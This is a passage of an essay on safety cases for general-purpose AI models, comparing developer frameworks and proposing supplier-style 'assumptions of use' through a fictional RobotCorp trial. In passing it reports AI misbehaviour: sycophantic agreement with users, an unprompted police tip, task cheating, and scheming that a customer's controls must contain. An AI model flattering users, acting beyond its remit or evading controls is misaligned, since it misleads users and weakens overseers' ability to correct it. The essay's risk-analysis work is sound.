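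Suppose a team with good tools uses a model that makes a harmful error in one answer out of 1,000, and reviewers catch 90% of the errors. One answer in 10,000 then does harm. A clinic uses the same model without the tools, so the model makes a harmful error in one answer out of 50, and busy staff who have come to trust it catch 10% of the errors. About 180 answers in 10,000 do harm there. The premise that no setting is more dangerous than the testers' worst case is false for this kind of harm, even though the testers may have been right about misuse.

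A low score can be reassuring about misuse but worrying about mistakes. The general weaknesses that held gpt-oss back at hacking, such as giving up too soon, would also limit an attacker, but they are a problem for a hospital that wants the model to look after its computers. Shah and colleagues write that a major part of reducing mistakes is making AI systems more capable, which tends to make misuse more dangerous. They also expect the potential harm from mistakes to grow as systems act more independently, so a lower error rate won't necessarily mean less harm.

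Testing models in the worst context for errors instead wouldn't distinguish a good model from a bad one. That context would have enormous stakes and no checks, as in a system that could launch nuclear weapons by itself, and any model with an error rate above zero would fail. The developer first has to rule out some contexts, and a list of those that remain is an ODD.

Shah and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. When developers need more assurance against severe mistakes, they recommend keeping AI out of extreme-stakes settings, checking each action before the system carries it out, and introducing the system in stages, as the makers of self-driving cars have done. All three are decisions about where and how people use a model. The paper states that assessing misuse, mistakes and structural risks requires looking at the broader deployment context, and that only misalignment can be assessed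 by examining the model. On mistakes, this strongly supports the position of the safety engineers at York. But a developer that leaves the context open can't know whether its customers will take any of the three precautions.

### Do developers cover these harms elsewhere?

Developers can reply that they have other policies and tests for everyday harms, and this is largely true. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* (2025) reports tests of the model's safeguards, behaviour when working autonomously, alignment, tendency to cheat on tasks and potential to help with weapons. It also assesses the model's own potential welfare, one of the subdomains that no framework in the table addresses. Anthropic also disclosed the police tip voluntarily, in a report separate from both its system cards and its catastrophic risk reports.

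The tests didn't prevent the tip, though one failure doesn't make them bad tests. Even if they show that a model rarely takes unwanted actions, further argument is needed to establish how rare those actions must be, in which settings, and who would decide to withdraw the model if they became more common.

Tests for sycophancy have the same gap. In a study that Shah and colleagues cite, users asked a model to comment on an argument and mentioned whether they liked it. The model's verdict matched the user's opinion 80% of the time. Agreeing that often might only be irritating in a conversation about films, but it could be dangerous if the user is describing a delusion, so nobody can judge whether the rate is acceptable without knowing the context.

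Such tests may also come only after a model is released. In 2025, OpenAI launched an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users excessively, and withdrew it within days. The company acknowledged that it had no specific test for sycophancy before the launch. That October, it said it would add emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for future models. These tests address harms close to those in the states' complaints. A safety case could use the results as evidence, but OpenAI's framework doesn't require anyone to make that case.

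A second defence is that developers deliberately prioritise preventing catastrophe. Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that its framework addresses risks "in proportion to their severity". Shah and colleagues argue, more convincingly, that society can't wait to observe a severe harm before working out how to prevent it. With smaller harms, developers can release a product, see what goes wrong and fix it.

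But learning from smaller harms works only if somebody notices them. Nobody outside Anthropic knew about the police tip for 81 days, and harm in a private conversation may become known only through a lawsuit. The defence would also be more convincing if developers said which harms they had decided to handle by trial and error. OpenAI comes closest, since it tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Stelling and colleagues point out that the company doesn't explain which of these criteria the excluded risks fail. The measurability requirement is especially awkward because a serious harm can be hard to measure.

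In April 2026 Google added "tracked capability levels", which are meant to capture significant risks that appear before a model reaches a critical level. They apply to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and to misalignment and automated AI research. Google therefore now looks for less severe versions of some harms on its list, but it did not add a domain for mistakes.

A single safety case can also reasonably leave some harms out. A chapter on hiring would not improve a case about biological weapons, and different experts would have to write it. But when people rely on several cases together, somebody has to support the side-claim that the cases cover every important harm, and developers do little to support it. In Stelling and colleagues' review, all twelve developers scored 10% or less for having a process to find kinds of risk they hadn't listed. Google says it continues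 to assess whether other domains could pose significant or severe risks, which would help with an overlooked catastrophe but not with a harm below that level.

A developer could remove much of the confusion by publishing a list of the harms it considered, with the status of each and the name of any document that contains an argument about it. For many harms caused by model errors, the developer would have to state that no argument is possible until somebody chooses a use for the model. Whoever chooses the use, such as a hospital or brokerage, is then best placed to write the argument, provided the developer tells them what the model gets wrong and under which conditions.

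## Joining the two: stating assumptions of use for a general-purpose model

A company that makes microcontrollers, which are small computers on a chip, may not know whether a carmaker will use them to control the brakes or the windows. In several industries that buy such parts, safety standards divide the safety argument between the supplier and the integrator, the company that builds the part into a product. The supplier publishes its assumptions of use, which are the conditions under which its safety claims about the part hold. The integrator checks that its design meets those conditions and argues that the product is safe.

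### Parts made before their use is known

ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems, calls such a part a "safety element out of context". The name is slightly misleading. *A Semi-Formal Verification Methodology for Efficient Configuration Coverage* (2024) explains that the supplier has an assumed context in mind instead of a particular vehicle.

Šljivo, Gallina and colleagues illustrate the process in *Using Safety Contracts to Guide the Integration of Reusable Safety Elements* with software that moves the lifting arm of a construction machine to a preset position. The supplier first makes assumptions about what the machine will need from the software and what will surround the software. It might assume that a late command could injure somebody, so the software must handle delays safely. The supplier then builds the software, gathers evidence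 that it meets these assumed requirements, and records the conditions under which each result holds. For example, a response time may hold only for one processor and one set of compiler settings.

The machine's manufacturer then compares the supplier's assumptions with its design. If they don't match, the manufacturer can change the machine, modify the software or choose another product. Once they match, it can use the supplier's evidence in its safety case, but it still has to show that the whole machine is safe. Šljivo and colleagues use the same arm software in two different machines, each of which needs its own argument.

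This is harder for a product that already exists. *Certify the Uncertified* (2022) considers whether carmakers could use Jailhouse, virtualization software that wasn't written for vehicles. No public documents described its planning or design, so someone would have to write that documentation from scratch. Developers of existing AI models might be in a similar position.

Under IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, the supplier states its conditions of use in a safety manual. The 61508 Association's *Functional Safety Certificates and Safety Manuals* (2022) explains that the manufacturer and the integrator both have to contribute, because the manufacturer knows how its part fails, while the integrator knows the rest of the system, its surroundings and how it will be maintained. Many parts also come with a certificate, but the standard doesn't require one, and a part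 with a certificate but no manual doesn't comply. The Association warns that figures on a certificate may describe only the best case. A model's benchmark scores have much the same weakness when they are published without the conditions that produced them.

EN 50129, the European standard for railway signalling, has application conditions, rules that anyone using the equipment must follow. It also distinguishes generic safety cases from specific ones. According to BSI's *BS EN 50129* (2026), the British edition of a revision approved in April, national railways should be able to accept one another's approvals of generic products, but not of individual installations. Ireland's railway regulator, CRR, lets a project cite generic cases in support, but only a case for the specific project can lead to acceptance. Claim A, about attacks on critical infrastructure, resembles a generic product case,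 while Claim B, about RobotCorp's coding agent, resembles a specific one.

A language model can also do harm when nothing has broken. ISO 21448, a companion standard for cars, covers functions that work as designed but aren't good enough for the situation. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) applies it to software that plans a car's path. The supplier documents the software's weaknesses, the conditions that trigger them, and the assumptions of use. The carmaker then checks those assumptions in the whole vehicle. This format would suit a coding model well. One entry might record that the model tends to invent functions when using an unfamiliar software library.

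### Claims with conditions attached

Šljivo and colleagues express the supplier's promises as contracts, each of which pairs assumptions about the surroundings with a guarantee about the part. A strong contract has to hold wherever anyone uses the part. A weak contract holds only where some further assumptions are also true. If U stands for the basic assumptions and V for the further ones, then:

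- U implies G, the strong guarantee
- U and V together imply H, the weak guarantee

A threat-scoped claim based on inability works like a strong contract, with very few assumptions in U. Claim B needs weak contracts as well, and the argument for it has three steps:

- the developer shows that U and V together imply H;
- RobotCorp shows that U and V are true in its product development team;
- RobotCorp shows that H, combined with its own controls, is enough for claim B.

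The developer doesn't have to visit RobotCorp, and RobotCorp doesn't have to repeat all of the developer's tests. If another department starts using the model, V may not be true there, which would rule out H but not G.

### What happened when RobotCorp tried it

Barrett and colleagues invented the firm RobotCorp for a trial they published in August 2026. Over 12 weeks, a team of four played the firm's safety experts and decision-maker. They tried to use Google DeepMind's published scheming case as a component safety case, meaning a supplier's safety case that a customer can build into its own.

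The case was of limited use to them because it relied on oversight inside Google, which a customer doesn't get when it buys the model, and concerned far larger losses than RobotCorp could accept. It also had unresolved defeaters, some of which DeepMind's own researchers had identified, but resolving them wouldn't have made the case fit RobotCorp's setting or loss threshold.

Barrett and colleagues report that frontier developers don't currently offer component safety cases, so customers have to design their own controls and prove that those controls work. They call this a "major structural problem" for a technology with millions of downstream deployers. An inability case that made no assumptions about oversight would help customers a great deal, but Barrett and colleagues doubt that such cases will remain possible for the most capable models. A case showing that a model is aligned, and so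 safe in any deployment, would serve the same purpose, but they know of none.

They recommend that developers supply three things with a model:

- application conditions, which set out the assumptions behind each claim and what the customer has to do;
- an analysis of the ways the model can fail, scheme or come under attack, with data on its reliability, so that customers don't have to work out the hazards backwards;
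- capability results that customers can use to decide how skilled an adversary their controls must withstand, tied to an identified configuration.

The last of these matters because RobotCorp had to guess. Its safety case assumes that the agent writes code at least as well as the firm's best reviewer. RobotCorp will use controls it doesn't need if the real agent is much weaker, but the controls may fail if it is stronger.

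The trial is limited evidence. RobotCorp is fictional, the team tried to reuse only one safety case, and nobody tested whether the recommended documents would have solved its problems. The team also left harm from mistakes and malicious people to separate safety cases that it didn't write, so even a perfect component case about scheming would have left much of claim B unsupported. Still, the mismatch in setting and threshold doesn't depend on RobotCorp's details, and most customers would probably encounter it.

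### What carries over from claim A

Suppose the developer has a sound case for claim A, that the model doesn't turn a technical non-expert into a capable attacker. RobotCorp could use some of the material that supports this claim.

| Material behind claim A | Use for claim B |
|---|---|
| Low scores at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software | Some evidence that the agent couldn't break into systems it has no permission to use, but little evidence about the code it has permission to write |
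| Records of how the model failed the test puzzles | Suggestions for a list of likely coding errors, although hacking puzzles differ from robot control |
| The prompts, tools and hints that testers provided | A way to check whether RobotCorp's scaffold makes the agent more capable than the version in the tests |
| The conclusion that a non-expert stays below apprentice level | Very little, because RobotCorp's engineers are experts who already have access to the code |

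The low scores may also be a warning, since a model that misses weaknesses in other people's software may miss them in its own.

Claim B therefore needs a guarantee about ordinary work. The developer might guarantee, for example, that no more than one in 1,000 of the agent's code changes contains a serious fault. It would then have to publish the conditions under which that figure holds. These six are invented for illustration:

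| Assumption of use | How RobotCorp could check it |
|---|---|
| The customer runs the model version, scaffold and permissions listed in the manual | Compare its configuration record with the manual |
| The agent writes only in C++ or Python, the languages the developer tested | Search the code repository for other languages |
| Every task comes with written requirements, including any limits on speed and force | Read a random sample of tasks |
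| The agent can't alter the tests or the settings that limit a robot's speed and force | Try to alter them from the agent's account |
| The agent reads no text that an outside attacker could have written | Inspect its network permissions and try to open an outside page |
| The customer has protection against injury that doesn't depend on the agent's code | Run deliberately faulty code on a robot in an empty test area |

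Most of these describe the conditions of the developer's tests. The one about protection against injury limits how far a customer may rely on the guarantee, since even a low error rate leaves some faults.

RobotCorp can use the guarantee to calculate how good its own controls need to be. If the agent makes 2,000 changes in three months, the firm should expect about two serious faults. Its safety case allows a 1 in 40,000 chance of unacceptable harm through mistakes, so if any serious fault could cause such harm, the controls must let through no more than 1 in 80,000. Suppose code review and testing stop 99% of the faults, and physical limits on the robot make 99.9% of the rest harmless. Then 1 in 100,000 gets through, and the risk is about 1 in 50,000, which is within the allowance.

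RobotCorp would have to defend both percentages. It would also have to show that faults subtle enough for a reviewer to miss aren't the ones that the physical limits handle badly. And because RobotCorp counts harm over the whole life of its robots, the physical limits must still work years after the agent wrote the code.

The guarantee also leaves out deliberate harm. An error rate measured while the model was trying to help does not bound what it would do if it were scheming or if a hostile employee were instructing it. RobotCorp needs a separate argument for each case, and the low hacking scores would support those arguments only a little.

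### Objections and replies

Neither AI developers nor chip makers can foresee every use of their products. The chip maker Renesas designs safety elements around certain use cases, then confirms its assumptions with customers at the start of development, according to one of its engineers in Electronic Specifier's *Components taken out of context*. An AI developer could do the same for a few major uses, such as writing software, and state that it makes no context-scoped claim about the others.

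The comparison with chips is weaker for testing. According to *A Semi-Formal Verification Methodology*, a supplier under ISO 26262 should verify an element in every possible configuration or justify not doing so. A chip has a finite number of settings, but a prompt can be almost any text, so an AI developer will always have to argue from a sample of prompts, and users may go well beyond it. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute gives the example of very long conversations, which can weaken a model's safety training in ways its developers didn't anticipate.

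The method also doesn't work for a public chatbot, which has no integrator. ISO 26262 doesn't allow a whole vehicle function to be treated as an element out of context. By the same logic, a developer that sells a finished product has to make the whole safety argument itself.

Assumptions of use mostly concern the customer's own systems, so the customer can check most of them without seeing into the model. But RobotCorp can't easily verify the developer's guarantee. IEC 61508 requires an independent assessment, and the 61508 Association thinks it makes sense to assess the part separately from the finished system, with access to confidential design information. METR's review of OpenAI's tests on gpt-oss was a small step toward this kind of assessment.

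But an assessor would have a harder job with a model than with a circuit, because engineers can predict a circuit's failure rate from data on its standard components, and nobody can do this with a model's weights. The assessor would have to rely on tests, and RobotCorp would have to compare the published error rate with the faults it finds. The Association recommends that engineers keep checking their predictions in this way for any installed system.

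Updates are a practical problem. If a new version of the model made serious faults twice as often, RobotCorp's risk would rise from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 25,000 and exceed its allowance, even though nothing at RobotCorp had changed. Under Barrett and colleagues' plan, an updated agent may propose code but can't merge it into the product until it passes revalidation. This is a sensible compromise, but it only works if the developer announces every change and keeps the old version available while customers run their tests.

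People who misuse a model won't keep to the assumptions of use. The Knight essay points out that carmakers have to allow for "ordinary abuse" of a vehicle even if the contract forbids it. For RobotCorp, this might include an engineer lending the agent a personal password to save time, and the developer should expect and test for that. The developer still needs a threat-scoped claim for deliberate attackers, because it would be circular to support a claim about weapons by assuming that nobody will try to build one.

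The objection I would expect customers to press hardest is that assumptions of use shift responsibility onto them.

Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions*, part of the chip supplier's safety documentation, requires the integrator to verify and fulfil every assumption. An AI developer could exploit such a rule by assuming that "the customer checks all output". This would protect the developer, but RobotCorp would learn almost nothing from it. The 61508 Association warns that impressive statements of conformity are "meaningless or misleading if they are nullified by the small print".

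An assumption is fair if the customer can check it at reasonable cost. The developer should state which guarantee fails if an assumption is false, and keep the list of assumptions short and precise enough for people to follow. Even so, a small business or a town council may lack the staff to check them. The Knight essay suggests shared infrastructure for some of this work. Dividing safety work between companies is difficult even in the car industry, where *Safety Element out of Context* (2012) described problems with the method among carmakers, their suppliers and chip makers.

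Some customers will find they can't meet the conditions. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) argues that in many safety-critical settings, avoiding general-purpose AI and using simpler models or other solutions may be more logical. A good list of assumptions would help RobotCorp reach that decision before spending much money. The developer would lose a sale, which is a reason to have someone independent review the list.

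The Knight essay also makes the broader criticism that reducing hazards one component at a time may not reduce harm, because harm often comes from interactions between components. RobotCorp's own safety case can cover interactions inside its robots, but not harm that builds up across customers, such as when the agent repeats one flaw in thousands of firms' products. The essay recommends that deployers assess the risks of their own uses but not systemic risks. The developer is better placed to notice a flaw that recurs across its customers, so it should keep responsibility for the claim about the total harm across them.

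### Existing guidance on scope

Companies that want to define a use already have some guidance. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the American standards institute. Organisations following the framework consider why they are developing a system, what it requires, who has a stake in it and which features of the setting will matter. NIST also refers to use-case profiles, which adapt this general guidance to sectors such as finance and healthcare. A profile for makers of industrial robots could raise much the same questions for RobotCorp as Khlaaf's ODD categories do, but RobotCorp couldn't learn from it what the model's developer had assumed.

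There is much less guidance on the boundary between the two companies. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 suggests that each organisation determine its role, such as producer, provider or customer, but the review finds that frontier AI blurs these roles. For instance, if RobotCorp fine-tuned the model on its own code, it would be partly a producer, and the developer's error rate would no longer apply. There are proposals for "AI bills of materials", which list what a system is made from, but the review finds no standard way to list a system's dependencies or record who is responsible at each interface. It warns that this creates blind spots where components meet.

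The review also finds that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. It classes this as a failure of implementation, but sees the boundary problem as a challenge to traditional risk management itself. The second judgement may be a little pessimistic, since the car, industrial and railway standards all deal with parts whose final use is unknown. Still, Šljivo and colleagues note that the car standard, ISO 26262, specifies what information an integrator needs but not how to reuse it systematically.

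Use-case profiles could supply part of what is missing if developers wrote their assumptions to fit them. A standards body might publish a profile for coding agents at machinery firms, and each developer could state which parts of the profile its guarantees cover. RobotCorp could then compare suppliers and focus its own checks on how its factory differs from the profile.
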